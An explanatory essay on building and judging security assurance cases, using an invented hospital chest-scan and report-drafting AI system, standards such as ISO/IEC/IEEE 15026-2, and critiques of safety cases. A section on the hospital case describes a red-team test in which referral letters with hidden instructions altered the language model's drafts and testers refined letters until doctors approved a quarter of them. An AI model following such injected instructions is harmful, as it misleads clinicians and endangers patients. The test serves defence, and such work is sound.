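| Setting and definitions | Usually part of the claim | Context | "Weights" includes compressed copies |
| What the hospital takes for granted | Usually part of the argument | Assumption | No backup contains the weights |

The extra symbols are helpful in security because attackers look for assumptions they can make false. However, *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (Mohamad, 2023) reviewed 51 studies and found that their examples seldom used the context and assumption symbols. GSN has also gained a way to show objections. The Safety Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) lists "dialectic" among the additions, which lets a reviewer put a defeater (a specific reason for doubt) in the diagram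 next to the claim it challenges.

### What ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 asks for

The international standard for assurance cases, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 (*Systems and software engineering*, 2022), can be used with either notation or with none. It requires a case to have a main claim with its supporting argument, a set of evidence, and a narrative introduction. A case is incomplete if its main argument still contains a placeholder for missing reasoning.

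The standard's most practical requirement is that each item of evidence include the artefact itself, the scope within which it applies, its uncertainty, and the assumptions behind it. Suppose two outside testers spent ten days in November 2026 trying to copy the hospital's model weights, starting with an ordinary employee's login, and failed. The artefact is their report. Its scope is the server as it stood that month, and attackers who start with an ordinary login. The result is uncertain partly because a criminal gang might spend months on the attack and the hospital chose and paid the testers. One assumption is that nobody has changed the server's settings since. These details make a reader much less likely to treat the report as proof that nobody can steal the model.

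ISO/IEC/IEEE define an assurance case as giving a "convincing and sound argument", where "sound" has the strict logical meaning that the premises are true and the conclusion must follow from them. Hardly any security argument could meet that test if the claim were simply that attackers will fail. But the standard allows the claim to include limits, such as a probability or an expiry date, and evidence can support a claim such as "the chance of theft this year is low".

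A case should provide confidence in proportion to the risk reduction the system needs, so the hospital's case can be much shorter than a leading AI developer's. The standard also expects the author to start the case early in the lifecycle and maintain it until the end. But it sets no requirements for the quality of the contents, so an organisation could follow the structure exactly and still produce a poor argument.

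### Why security is harder to argue than safety

CESG, then the UK government's technical authority for information security, commissioned the University of York to study why to build security cases and how far the methods had developed. CESG's *Security Assurance Cases* (2011) says that it was already certifying products and running penetration tests. These activities produce evidence, and a security case provides the argument that connects that evidence to a conclusion.

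Methods from safety engineering must be adapted for security, mainly because attackers react to safeguards. If two safety valves each fail once in every 1,000 demands and their failures are independent, both will fail about once in a million demands. Security safeguards are rarely independent. If an administrator's login can switch off two safeguards, and an attacker has a 1% chance of stealing it, the pair will fail at least 1% of the time, however good each safeguard is separately.

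Bandur, Lawford and colleagues, in *Using Assurance Cases to Prevent Malicious Behaviour from Targeting Safety Vulnerabilities*, examined an ordinary safety case for a takeaway coffee cup, looking for steps that would fail if somebody wanted to hurt customers. The original case assumed that nobody had built toxic material into the cup and that people would follow the storage instructions, neither of which holds against a poisoner. The revised case restricts and monitors the storeroom, vets the people who can enter, and requires at least two people to check the packages for tampering each week.

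The hospital could examine a safety case for its model in the same way. For example, the case might assume that wrong diagnoses in the training data are honest mistakes that occur more or less at random, whereas a saboteur would put them all where they do most harm. But Bandur and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not a full security analysis. It finds attacks that could make a product unsafe, so it would probably miss the theft of patients' scans, which would leave the model working normally.

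Evidence about security also goes out of date quickly. An engineer can expect a memory board to fail about as often next year as it did last year. But a penetration test from January may be worthless in February if somebody publishes a new flaw in the server's software, even if the hospital has changed nothing. Each piece of security evidence therefore needs a review date, and a claim about security should cover a limited period.

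The case is also valuable to an attacker, because it lists the routes the hospital has considered, the safeguards that block them and the risks the hospital has accepted. The hospital should therefore include the case among the assets it protects and give most engineers only the branch they work on. At least one reviewer still needs to see the whole case, because attackers can exploit a gap between two branches that each look complete.

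### Building the case from assets

Mohamad, a software engineering researcher in Gothenburg, worked with colleagues and vehicle manufacturers to develop CASCADE, a method for building assurance cases. It follows the car industry's cybersecurity standard and builds the case's argument from the assets that an attacker might want.

The author first writes the main claim and lists the assets. For each asset, the author decides which of three properties matter: confidentiality, integrity (nobody has altered it) and availability. Each pair of asset and property becomes a security goal. For example, an integrity goal for the hospital might be that nobody should be able to replace its model weights with an altered file.

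The author then thinks like an attacker. One threat to this goal is that a gang installs a model that misses tumours. The gang could steal an engineer's login or send the hospital a fake update, and each of these is an attack path. For each path, the author assesses the risk and decides whether to accept, reduce or transfer it, for example to an insurer. The hospital might reduce the risk of a fake update by having the server reject any file without a valid signature. Its evidence would be a test in which the server rejected such a file.

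Mohamad suggests that if whoever writes the case can't find evidence for a claim, either the claim is still too general or the product needs to change. Building the case can therefore reveal a missing safeguard before an attacker finds it.

CASCADE also has checks on the case itself. Wherever the author divides a claim into smaller ones, the case includes a "completeness claim" that the division leaves out nothing relevant. Wherever evidence appears, the case includes a "confidence claim" that the evidence is good enough. Both kinds of claim need evidence of their own. As a practical way to support a completeness claim, Bandur and colleagues propose having an independent team of experts search for anything the authors missed. If the team finds nothing, that is better support than the authors' own assurance, though it is not proof.

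A case built this way can become very large. Three assets with three properties each produce nine goals, and if each goal has four threats with three attack paths each, the case has to address 108 paths. CASCADE reduces the work by putting company-wide measures, such as staff training, in a general section that the company can reuse for other products.

A security expert at Volvo Trucks found that CASCADE suited the company's way of working. A study at a large medical device manufacturer identified 17 uses for security cases, including deciding whether a product was ready for release. Both evaluations looked at whether the method was practical, which is easier to establish than whether it made products more secure.

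### The hospital's case

The case below covers the hospital's chest-scan model and the language model that drafts reports from its findings. All the details are invented. The case is written as a claim tree, which *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, UK Ministry of Defence guidance on ASEMS Online, treats as similar to GSN. Each indented line supports or explains the line above it. The author could use CASCADE to work out the details within each stage.

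- Top claim: During 2027, the safeguards on version 3 of the chest-scan system, as used in the hospital's radiology department, are sufficient against criminal gangs and against employees who misuse ordinary access. The hospital's public report describes these safeguards accurately.
  - Context: "Sufficient" means that the safeguards block every likely attack route to the patient data, the model or its reports, except where the board has accepted the remaining risk. The claim does not cover foreign intelligence services or the six engineers who can copy the weights.
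  - Argument: A table matches every attack route in the threat model (claim 2) with a safeguard (claim 1) or an accepted risk (claim 4).
  - Claim 1: The safeguards work at every stage of the lifecycle.
    - 1.1 Design: The system can draft reports but cannot change patient records.
      - Evidence: The system's permissions, and a test in which it failed to edit any of 50 dummy records.
    - 1.2 Data collection: Nobody tampered with the training scans or their diagnoses.
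      - Evidence: A record of where each scan came from, and a radiologist's check of 1,000 of the 80,000 scans, chosen at random, which found no tampering.
      - Defeater A: A check of 1,000 scans could easily miss 50 altered ones.
    - 1.3 Training: Only approved code ran in the training environment.
      - Evidence: The signed list of software packages, the training server's logs, and a search for exposed access keys.
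    - 1.4 Testing: Only six engineers can copy the weights, and each needs a colleague's approval except in an emergency.
      - Evidence: A year of access logs, which those engineers cannot edit, and the outside testers' report from November 2026.
    - 1.5 Deployment: A malicious referral letter cannot put a false report into a patient's record.
      - Evidence: A test with 200 letters containing hidden instructions. In 14 cases the draft report changed, but the system never filed one without a doctor's approval.
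      - Defeater B: A busy doctor might approve an altered draft.
    - 1.6 Maintenance: No update reaches the live system until it has passed the security tests again.
      - Evidence: Test records for every update in 2026, and a drill in which the server rejected an unsigned update.
    - 1.7 Retirement: Nobody can use version 2 or recover patient data from it.
      - Evidence: Deletion records, a search of the hospital's servers and backups, and failed attempts to log in with the old keys.
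  - Claim 2: The threat model includes every route that these attackers are likely to use.
    - Evidence: Independent experts made their own list before seeing the hospital's. They found two extra routes, which the hospital added, and a second team found no more.
  - Claim 3: The safeguards are proportionate to the possible harm.
    - Evidence: The hospital's costing, which includes losses to patients, and its reasons for rejecting other safeguards.
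  - Claim 4: The board understood the residual risk and accepted it.
    - Evidence: A signed list of the remaining risks with an expiry date for each, and the written opinion of the head of patient safety.
  - Claim 5: The public report is accurate.
    - Evidence: A table that links each statement in the report to a claim in this case, and an outside reviewer's comparison of the two documents.

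The line marked "argument" is easy to overlook. Without it, the hospital could have seven well-tested safeguards and a thorough list of attack routes without noticing that one route avoids all seven.

Claim 4 could also become a loophole. The definition of "sufficient" allows the board to accept any gap by signing for it, so a careless board could make a badly protected system count as sufficient. For this reason, the evidence includes an opinion from somebody responsible for patients rather than for the budget, and a reviewer should read claims 3 and 4 together.

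### Answering the two defeaters

The numbers in Defeater A are correct. If somebody had altered 50 of the 80,000 scans, a random check of 1,000 would miss all 50 about 53% of the time. The hospital therefore compares every training scan and diagnosis with the original in its records archive, which the training team can't edit. A computer can do the comparison, and in this example every scan and diagnosis matches.

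But the comparison wouldn't detect a radiologist who deliberately recorded a false diagnosis. So the hospital has to narrow claim 1.2 to "nobody tampered with the scans or diagnoses after the radiologist signed the report". It adds the possibility of a deliberately false diagnosis to the list of risks for the board.

To answer defeater B, the hospital runs a simulation in which doctors review 100 altered drafts among many normal ones. They catch 95. Since 7% of the malicious letters altered the draft and doctors missed 5% of the altered drafts, it seems about one malicious letter in 290 would succeed.

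This calculation assumes the attacker sends letters at random. A real attacker would revise a letter until it produced a believable draft. The hospital therefore asks the outside testers to do the same, and their best letter changes the draft every time. Doctors approve 12 of 50 altered drafts, or 24%, so claim 1.5 is false. The hospital then adds a safeguard that shows the chest-scan model's own finding beside the draft and requires a second doctor if the two disagree. The testers try again with new letters, and doctors approve only one altered draft in 50.

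The hospital can't return to the original wording of its claim, because one attack still succeeded. With a test this small, the true success rate of attacks could be as high as about 9%. The hospital can claim that the safeguards stop most malicious letters, and the board has to decide whether to accept the risk from the rest.

### When the hospital must revise the case

The hospital should decide in advance which events require reopening the assurance case, because people under pressure to release an update have a reason to call it minor.

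| Event | Claims to review |
|---|---|
| The hospital retrains the model or uses a new source of scans | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| The supplier changes the language model | 1.1, 1.5 and 1.6 |
| Somebody relaxes an approval rule or grants a new permission | 1.1, 1.4 and 4 |
| Researchers publish a new attack on one of the safeguards | 2 and every claim that relies on the safeguard |
| The hospital or a supplier has a breach or a near miss | All |
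| The outside test is a year old | 1.4 |
| A foreign state begins to attack similar systems | The top claim, 2, 3 and 4 |

Until the review is complete, the hospital should treat the affected claims as unsupported.

Lee and colleagues point out that a supplier may update a language model without telling its customers, so the evidence can become invalid without the hospital knowing. The hospital can ask for a contract that requires notice of updates. It can also run its 200 test letters every week. A sudden change in the results would suggest that the supplier has changed something, but the test would miss any change that didn't affect those letters.

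Someone must also be responsible for each piece of evidence. Mohamad and colleagues held seven focus groups with practitioners in organisations that make safety-critical products. They found that individual teams mostly managed security evidence without an organisation-wide system, and that the main problems were organisational rather than technical. In the hospital, a reviewer might find that the access logs belong to the IT department and the test letters to radiology, and that nobody has compared their dates.

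### One case with a public and a confidential version

ISO/IEC/IEEE accept that different readers may need different cases for the same system. The hospital could keep the full case for its reviewers and regulators and publish a shorter version. Every public statement has to follow from a claim that the full case supports, so it can be weaker than that claim but not stronger. Editors can easily break this rule by accident when they cut qualifications to shorten sentences.

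| What the confidential case supports | What the hospital can publish | What would claim too much |
|---|---|---|
| Six named engineers can copy the weights. They used the emergency procedure twice in 2026, without a colleague's approval. | "Six engineers can copy the model. They normally need a colleague's approval, but made two emergency copies without it in 2026." | "Nobody can copy the model without a colleague's approval." |
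| Two testers who started with an ordinary login failed to copy the weights in ten days. The report describes each method they tried. | "Two outside testers with an ordinary employee's login failed to copy the model in ten days in November 2026." | "Independent experts have confirmed that nobody can steal the model." |
| Doctors approved one of 50 drafts that testers had altered. The case includes the letter that succeeded. | "In our latest test, doctors stopped 49 of 50 altered reports." | "Our system is protected against malicious letters." |

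A public version can also mislead even when every statement in it is true. If the hospital published its results for six lifecycle stages and left out the seventh, most readers wouldn't notice. The public version should therefore keep the upper part of the tree, including which attackers it excludes, and mark where the hospital has removed something.

Mohamad found that car manufacturers face a similar problem with suppliers who won't share all their security evidence. One solution is to show the confidential part as a black box and describe what it contains. For claim 1.4, the hospital could state that the evidence includes a November 2026 test report, that the report is withheld because it describes the server's defences, and that an outside reviewer has read it.

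Readers who can't see the evidence have to rely on the reviewer. The public version of the assurance case should therefore report what the reviewer concluded and, if nobody outside the hospital has seen the evidence, say so. An outside reviewer's agreement that a test supports the hospital's claim deserves more trust than the hospital's own statement that it tested the server and found no way in.

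The public and confidential versions of the case can also stop matching. If the testers find a serious flaw, the hospital updates the confidential case that day but can't describe the flaw publicly until it has repaired it. It can still withdraw the public statement that is no longer true. An attacker might guess the reason, so the hospital should choose wording that doesn't reveal which safeguard failed. For example, it could suspend the whole deployment claim during the review.

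### What is missing from Anthropic's table of measures

Anthropic's May 2025 account of its ASL-3 safeguards already has several parts of an assurance case. It sets a goal, to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", and names the attackers and the routes they might use. A table matches the company's measures to the standard's four criteria: threat modelling, security frameworks, audits, and the protection of models on other companies' systems.

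The table lets a reader see quickly that Anthropic has done something about each criterion. Under "audits", it lists outside validation, continuous improvement, penetration testing and a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. But running penetration tests doesn't show that the weights are safe. A reader would also need to know that the testers were as capable as the criminals Anthropic wants to stop, that they failed to reach the weights or the company closed the routes they found, and that the systems haven't changed much since.

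The rest of the account supplies some of the reasoning that the table lacks.

| Step from the measures to sufficient protection | What Anthropic published |
|---|---|
| Each measure blocks a particular attack route | Explained for some measures, such as approved software against malware on employees' devices |
| The measure applies everywhere it is needed | Admits that there are exceptions and bypasses |
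| The measure works against the named attackers | Mentions simulated attacks and penetration tests, but gives no success rates |
| The measures together cover all the likely routes | Lists six routes and reports that outside partners checked the coverage, but not what they found |
| Meeting the four criteria makes the weights "highly protected" | No explanation |

The last step is the hardest to support because three of the four criteria mainly concern things a company does, such as modelling threats, following frameworks and arranging audits. A company could do all of them conscientiously and still have a server that criminals can enter. To reach the conclusion, a reader needs reason to think that companies which do these things usually keep criminals out, or direct evidence that Anthropic kept them out.

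Some entries in Anthropic's table describe requirements instead of results. For other companies' systems, the table lists controls that partners "must" implement, but a reader would need evidence that they have done so. The limit on outgoing data, which Anthropic discusses separately, was also unfinished. The company expected to eventually set it low enough to make undetected theft very difficult. An assurance case that followed 15026-2 could include a placeholder for this missing support to show readers that the argument was incomplete.

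Anthropic didn't present the table as an assurance case, and it said it wasn't claiming total assurance. It may have better arguments in private. It referred readers to a separate report for a fuller discussion of whether its misuse safeguards were sufficient, but it gave no such reference for security.

### Templates for AI safety cases

Researchers have begun to publish templates, which are partly completed arguments that a developer can adapt. Most of these address what a model might do, and few deal directly with attacks on the developer.

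A widely cited template by Goemans and others helps a developer argue that its model can't give significant help with cyberattacks. Lee and colleagues use it as an example of building a case from tests of a model's abilities. Such an argument shows that the developer may need fewer safeguards, because a thief would gain little, but it doesn't show that any safeguard is sufficient. It is therefore useful for supporting a claim about proportionality, like claim 3 in the hospital's case.

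Testing only the version a developer sells gives too little reason to relax security, because a thief can train the stolen weights further or connect the model to hacking tools. To show what the stolen model could do, the developer would have to test its model after similar training and with similar tools.

Habli and colleagues include misuse safeguards in their argument for whole AI systems. The branch on general-purpose models covers the risks from particular abilities and the "guardrails" against them, and its evidence comes from tests, independent audits and simulated attacks. A separate branch covers the wider system in which people use the model. Both matter for the hospital's language model. Its supplier might have good evidence that the filters catch most hidden instructions, but only the hospital can show what happens when one gets through and a tired doctor reads the draft.

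Lee and colleagues want developers to connect their claims to live measurements, so that the case changes as the system does. This would suit security, where evidence quickly goes out of date. For example, software could mark claim 1.4 as unsupported as soon as the access logs stopped arriving. Software can do this for facts it measures, but it wouldn't detect that a gang had invented a new attack, so people would still have to review the threat model.

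They also propose a shared registry in which government agencies could store and compare approved cases. A small hospital, for example, could then start from a case that reviewers had already examined. But an intruder who broke into a registry of confidential security cases would learn which attack routes every contributor had left open, so the registry should either hold only public versions or be protected at least as well as the most valuable system it describes.

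## Whether assurance cases lead to better judgements

After a first test had gone well, the invented hospital asked its testers to try harder, and so discovered that doctors were approving altered reports. A real hospital might have stopped after the first test and put the good result in its assurance case. The argument would have looked just as tidy, and a regulator might have accepted it.

Assurance cases might make reviewers more accurate, or they might only make them easier to convince. If cases improve judgement, reviewers who read them should accept more secure systems and fewer insecure ones, rather than more of both. Engineers have argued about this for years, mostly in connection with safety cases, but have collected little evidence.

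### Confirmation bias and the loss of a Nimrod

The best-known critic is Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT. Her main worry in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016) is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion and to neglect the rest. Someone whose job is to argue that a system is safe has a conclusion before starting work. According to Hawkins's summary in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), she also objects that companies write the case after they have finished the design, and that the work can become a paperwork exercise. These problems make one another worse, because a team that has already built the product and needs a document quickly has little reason to look for evidence that the product is unsafe.

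The bias may also affect the reviewer. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one participant described Leveson's view that regulators who read a developer's argument start to think like the developer and stop acting as adversaries. Peter Ladkin of Bielefeld University replied by asking why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs don't suffer badly from the same bias. The question is fair, though civil aviation could have a good record for other reasons. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports that writing a safety case without confirmation bias is extremely difficult or even impossible. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists a further criticism, that the value of a case depends on the regulatory culture around it.

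Confirmation bias probably does more damage in security than in safety, because attackers will search for whatever the author overlooked.

Both sides of the dispute cite the loss of a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft that caught fire in the air over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod, with QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in his report, also titled *The Nimrod Review*, and said it missed the key dangers. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, he wrote that the people involved treated the case as a "tick-box"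 exercise because they widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after flying for 30 years.

The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* treats the accident as a warning about the method, describing a "paperwork culture" in which employees spend their time writing elaborate arguments that a system is safe and do little to make it safe. Haddon-Cave condemned the way people had used the method, but he also concluded that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

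His conclusion doesn't show that the aircraft needed a safety case, because a competent inspection or an ordinary list of hazards might have revealed the same danger. The accident does show that a contractor, a ministry and an independent adviser can all let a very bad case through.

### Looking for reasons to doubt the case

Hawkins, of the University of York, accepts much of this criticism but thinks engineers can solve the problem by changing how they write cases. In his method, the author adds one level of the argument, then challenges it before adding the next.

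His example is an insulin pump. The author claims that the pump is adequately safe for routine use and divides the claim by hazard: low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. Before going any further, the author looks for ways this argument could fail. Patients might ignore the user's guide, the manufactured pump might differ from the design, and earlier pumps have caused allergic reactions, which the list of hazards omits. The author adds allergic reactions to the argument at once, while engineers can still choose different materials.

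Some defeaters are evidence that a claim is false, while others show that the evidence offered for the claim doesn't support it. If the hospital's logs showed a seventh engineer copying the model weights, its claim that only six can do so would be false. If the hospital found instead that the engineers could edit the logs, the claim might still be true, but the logs would no longer support it. Hawkins wants authors to record every challenge and its answer, so that later readers can see what the team considered.

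He also separates arguments about risk from arguments about confidence. The risk argument covers only what directly prevents harm, such as a server that rejects unsigned updates. A confidence argument gives reasons to trust one part of the risk argument, such as the experience of the people who tested the server. Mixing the two tends to produce long documents in which readers lose track of the main argument. Separating them makes it easier to notice when a case covers staff training at length but includes very little about what would stop an intruder.

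After these rounds of self-criticism, people other than the author review the case. They may know about failures elsewhere or notice an assumption the author never wrote down.

All this is sensible, but the author still decides which challenges are serious and whether the answers are good enough. In the pump example, the team considers whether users could modify the pump and dismisses the possibility because tests showed that the pump was tamper-proof. A security reviewer would ask who had tried to tamper with it, and for how long. Independent review doesn't fully solve the problem, since the Nimrod team had an independent adviser. Hawkins illustrates the method on a simplified pump and leaves its validation to future work, so we don't yet know how often authors who follow it resist confirmation bias.

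### How small doubts add up

Even an honest author's case can seem stronger than it is, because small doubts about each sub-claim add up. Suppose a claim depends on five independent sub-claims, each with a 95% chance of being true. The chance that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. A reviewer who checks the sub-claims one at a time may find each convincing and not notice the almost one in four chance that at least one is false.

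The problem gets worse as the case grows. The hospital's case has 11 sub-claims if the seven lifecycle stages count separately, and a case built from assets can easily have 108 attack paths.

| Number of independent sub-claims | Chance that all are true if each is 95% likely | Confidence needed in each for 95% overall |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 99.0% |
| 11 | 57% | 99.5% |
| 108 | 0.4% | 99.95% |

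Sub-claims are rarely fully independent. But if each of five sub-claims has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is at most 25%, however they are related. The chance that all five are true is therefore at least 75%, and could be as high as 95% if they would all fail for the same reason.

These figures are not the chance that the system is secure. Attackers may never find the gap left by a false sub-claim, and the author may have missed an attack route even if all the sub-claims are true.

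An author can increase confidence in a claim by supporting it with two independent arguments. If each has an 80% chance of being sound, there is a 96% chance that at least one is. In security, though, two arguments that look independent often depend on the same administrator's login being secure.

### Assurance 2.0

*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a stricter way of building and judging an assurance case. It involves examining whether the logic holds, how probable the claims are, what objections people have raised and which doubts remain. The aim is "indefeasible" confidence, which means that the people making the case have looked for problems so thoroughly that they don't expect new information to change the decision.

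Most people who write assurance cases accept steps in which the sub-claims strongly suggest the main claim. Bloomfield and Rushby require the main claim to follow necessarily, because a gap in the logic could hide a flaw. They attach a "side-claim" to each step, stating what must be true for the main claim to follow. Where a step divides a claim into smaller ones, the side-claim is much like CASCADE's completeness claim. The uncertainty remains, but reviewers can see it in the side-claim and ask for evidence.

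They also distinguish between what somebody measured and what the author wants to conclude from it. In the hospital's test, two testers failed to copy its model weights in ten days. The hospital wants to conclude from this that ordinary employees can't copy them. A reviewer can judge how well the test supports this conclusion by comparing how likely the result would be if the conclusion were true with how likely it would be if the conclusion were false. The mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing used a measure of this kind to break codes during the Second World War.

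Suppose, using invented figures, that the testers would fail 95% of the time against a secure server, and 60% of the time against an insecure one because ten days is short. If they fail, a reviewer who was 50% confident before the test should be only 61% confident afterwards. If better testers would fail just 10% of the time against an insecure server, the same result should raise the reviewer's confidence to 90%. The method partly answers Leveson's criticism, because the comparison requires reviewers to imagine that the claim is false. It also explains why ten more days with the same testers would add less than a different kind of evidence, such as an inspection of the server's settings.

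Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied Assurance 2.0 to a small part of the argument in the cyberattack template by Goemans and others. That part had only seven components, but to be 95% confident in the whole, they needed to be about 99.3% confident in each, whether they multiplied the probabilities or added up the doubts. They think developers would find such confidence very hard to reach, especially for judgements about the future, and that a complete case would be harder still.

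Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers bring in outsiders to challenge the safety case. They also suggest prioritising objections by how much damage each could do to the argument, how likely it is to be correct and how much work it would take to resolve. A developer with many open objections and a release date could use this ranking even without calculating a final probability.

### Formulas that hide a missing piece

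Many researchers have proposed formulas that combine a reviewer's confidence in each part of a case into a single number. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, tested 12 such techniques at NASA. They repeated the proposers' own examples where they could, then changed the inputs to see whether the answers still made sense. They found implausible answers for nine techniques. Two of the others had no worked example, and the example for the last was unsuitable for a fair test.

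In one example, the original inputs gave 89% confidence that a system was safe. Graydon and Holloway then reduced one input, the confidence that engineers had identified all the hazards, from 85% to 0.1%. The formula still gave 86% confidence, an unreasonable result when the list of hazards was almost certainly incomplete.

In another example, there was very poor evidence that one of the 21 hazards was controlled. The formula still gave the safety claim a score of 0.77 out of 1, because good evidence about the other hazards outweighed the poor evidence about that one. When Graydon and Holloway relabelled 19 of the hazards as one, without changing the system or the evidence, the score fell to 0.08. A formula like this would be dangerous in security, because a thief needs only one unprotected route.

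Graydon and Holloway argue that people who propose these techniques have to show that they work, and most had offered little more than an example with a plausible answer. Without that evidence, a number could make a weak case look more rigorous than it is. Graydon and Holloway don't claim that the underlying theories of probability are wrong, and a few bad answers don't prove that a technique usually fails.

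Barrett and colleagues try to make the inputs less subjective by having several language models play a panel of experts, so that outsiders can repeat the estimates. But repeatability isn't enough because, as Graydon and Holloway point out, a technique that always reported medium confidence would be perfectly repeatable and uninformative. Barrett and colleagues found it hard to put credible numbers on confidence, but thought that trying to could improve a case. At present, the numbers seem most useful for helping an author find the weakest part of an argument. They shouldn't be used to decide whether a system is ready for release.

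### What researchers have measured

In *Safety Cases* (2021), Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who support the method, concluded that the evidence for its value was weak. They found little serious research on whether the money spent on a safety case would do more good elsewhere, such as on following a detailed technical standard. The main study of effectiveness, which NASA published in 2017, relied on earlier literature and interviews. Other reports described successful projects, but without a comparison these were little more than anecdotes. The researchers added that most safety methods lack good evidence, because accidents are rare and experiments are expensive.

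Studies since then, and some earlier ones, have mostly collected people's opinions of the method. The table includes two tests of confidence techniques that Graydon and Holloway reviewed.

| Study | Participants | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohamad, car industry | Two large car manufacturers | Studied what the companies needed from security cases | 13 possible uses |
| Mohamad, CASCADE method | Security experts at one large vehicle manufacturer | Evaluated the method with them | The method suited the company's way of working |
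| Mohamad, medical industry | One large medical device manufacturer | Studied its regulations and development process | 17 possible uses, and a need for new guidelines and a new staff role |
| Cyra and Górski | 31 master's students | Asked them to rate steps in arguments, some of them twice | A student's two ratings typically differed by 0.6 to 1 step on a five-step scale |
| Nair and others | 21 safety experts | Presented a confidence technique and asked for opinions | 13 expected more accurate assessments, and 8 were neutral |
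| Alan Turing Institute's *Analysis of Survey Results* | 50 people who work with digital twins | Ran an online survey | 48% thought a tool for building assurance arguments would increase trust |

None of these studies measured whether any system became more secure, or compared reviewers who had an assurance case with reviewers who had a checklist or a standard. Habli and colleagues list the lack of controlled studies among the obstacles to judging the method.

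Mohamad's studies suggest that companies can use security cases in practice. But the researchers who designed CASCADE also evaluated it, and a company's staff may like a method even if it doesn't help them find flaws.

The students' ratings also suggest that one person may judge the same argument differently on two occasions. If so, a company can't be sure that a favourable review reflects the quality of its case. Master's students may be less consistent than experienced reviewers, though.

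The Alan Turing Institute recruited 50 people for a survey through newsletters and social media, and 33 of them were in the UK (*Survey Methodology and Information*). In the survey, 38% wanted more information about the tool and 14% saw no value in it. The result doesn't help to settle whether assurance cases lead to better judgements, because a case that was persuasive but wrong would also increase trust.

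The survey is more informative about current habits. Of the respondents, 68% did their assurance work in-house, mostly with teams that didn't specialise in it, and 64% reported on it verbally in meetings. Most said it would help them adopt the tool if someone demonstrated that building a case was worth the effort, but the studies in the table can't demonstrate this.

### Whether AI developers borrowed the right part

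Since 2024, AI researchers have outlined many safety cases for advanced models, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their safety frameworks. They usually justify the idea by pointing to its use in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) reply that this justification works only if AI developers also adopt those industries' methods. They think developers have so far mostly borrowed the name and the basic idea.

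Their main complaint is that AI researchers tend to write a safety case for a model that already exists, and to argue that it is safe to release because tests found nothing seriously wrong. Aircraft engineers also run tests, but their argument begins with decisions they made during design to prevent accidents. The complaint is close to Leveson's about cases written after the fact, although it comes from people who support the method. It also applies to security, because a developer that first examines its defences a week before release can't go back and change who had access to the training data a year earlier.

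Feakins and colleagues also criticise the structure of some of the arguments. In the cyberattack template, the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of attack rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. Other researchers want to turn successful arguments into fixed standards, which would remove the flexibility that led regulators to adopt safety cases.

An influential paper by Clymer and others suggests that reviewers should also read a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence has considered risk cases and rejected them. This objection is weaker than the others, because a ministry's decision isn't evidence that the idea fails, and a risk case would give reviewers the adversary that Leveson thinks they lack.

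As an alternative, Feakins and colleagues sketch a case that covers development, release and the period afterwards. To address the risk that a model could help someone make weapons, the developer would start with the training data, though it can't remove all the dangerous information. It would then train the model to refuse harmful requests, add further safeguards because that training is imperfect, and name the person who accepts the remaining risk.

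AI developers could reply that they can't design a model the way engineers design an engine. They often don't know what a model will be able to do until they have trained it, so tests on the finished model may be the best evidence available. Feakins and colleagues partly agree, since they expect many of the older industries' quantitative methods to work badly on AI. They also acknowledge that some of the papers they criticise mention earlier stages of development, and that Clymer and others thought their own framework could be adapted to decisions about whether to continue training. The developers' reply is much less convincing for security, because servers, access lists and staff vetting are ordinary engineering and management, which a developer can plan before training anything.

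Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, rejects safety cases for a different reason. He thinks they worsen people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. But their answer describes good practice, so it can't resolve Greenblatt's worry about how companies will actually behave.

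Habli co-wrote both the 2026 critique and the 2021 paper that found the evidence for safety cases weak. The two papers are consistent, but together they weaken the original justification, because even AI developers who faithfully copied the nuclear industry's methods would be adopting methods whose benefits nobody has measured well.

### An experiment with planted flaws

Habli and colleagues have outlined a study that would compare three ways of showing that aircraft software is safe: a structured safety case, a detailed log of hazards, and the records that an aviation software standard requires. Researchers would find out how well engineers understood the hazards, then count safety incidents over five years.

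A similar study of security would have to be very large. Suppose that 2% of organisations suffered a serious theft each year and that assurance cases cut this to 1%. Researchers would need to follow almost 500 organisations in each group for five years to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Some thefts would also go undiscovered.

Planting flaws would be quicker. Researchers could build many copies of a system like the hospital's and put a serious flaw in half of them, such as a backup account that skips the approval rule or a server changed after its last test. Authors who didn't know about the flaws would write an assurance case for each copy. Other authors would organise the same evidence under a standard checklist. The researchers would assign reviewers at random to read one version or the other, give them all the same time and ask whether they would accept the system.

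Half the systems must be sound, because if all of them were flawed, a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. The invented results below show how the two explanations would differ.

| What reviewers read | Sound systems accepted | Flawed systems accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist | 80% | 40% |
| Assurance case, if cases improve judgement | 85% | 20% |
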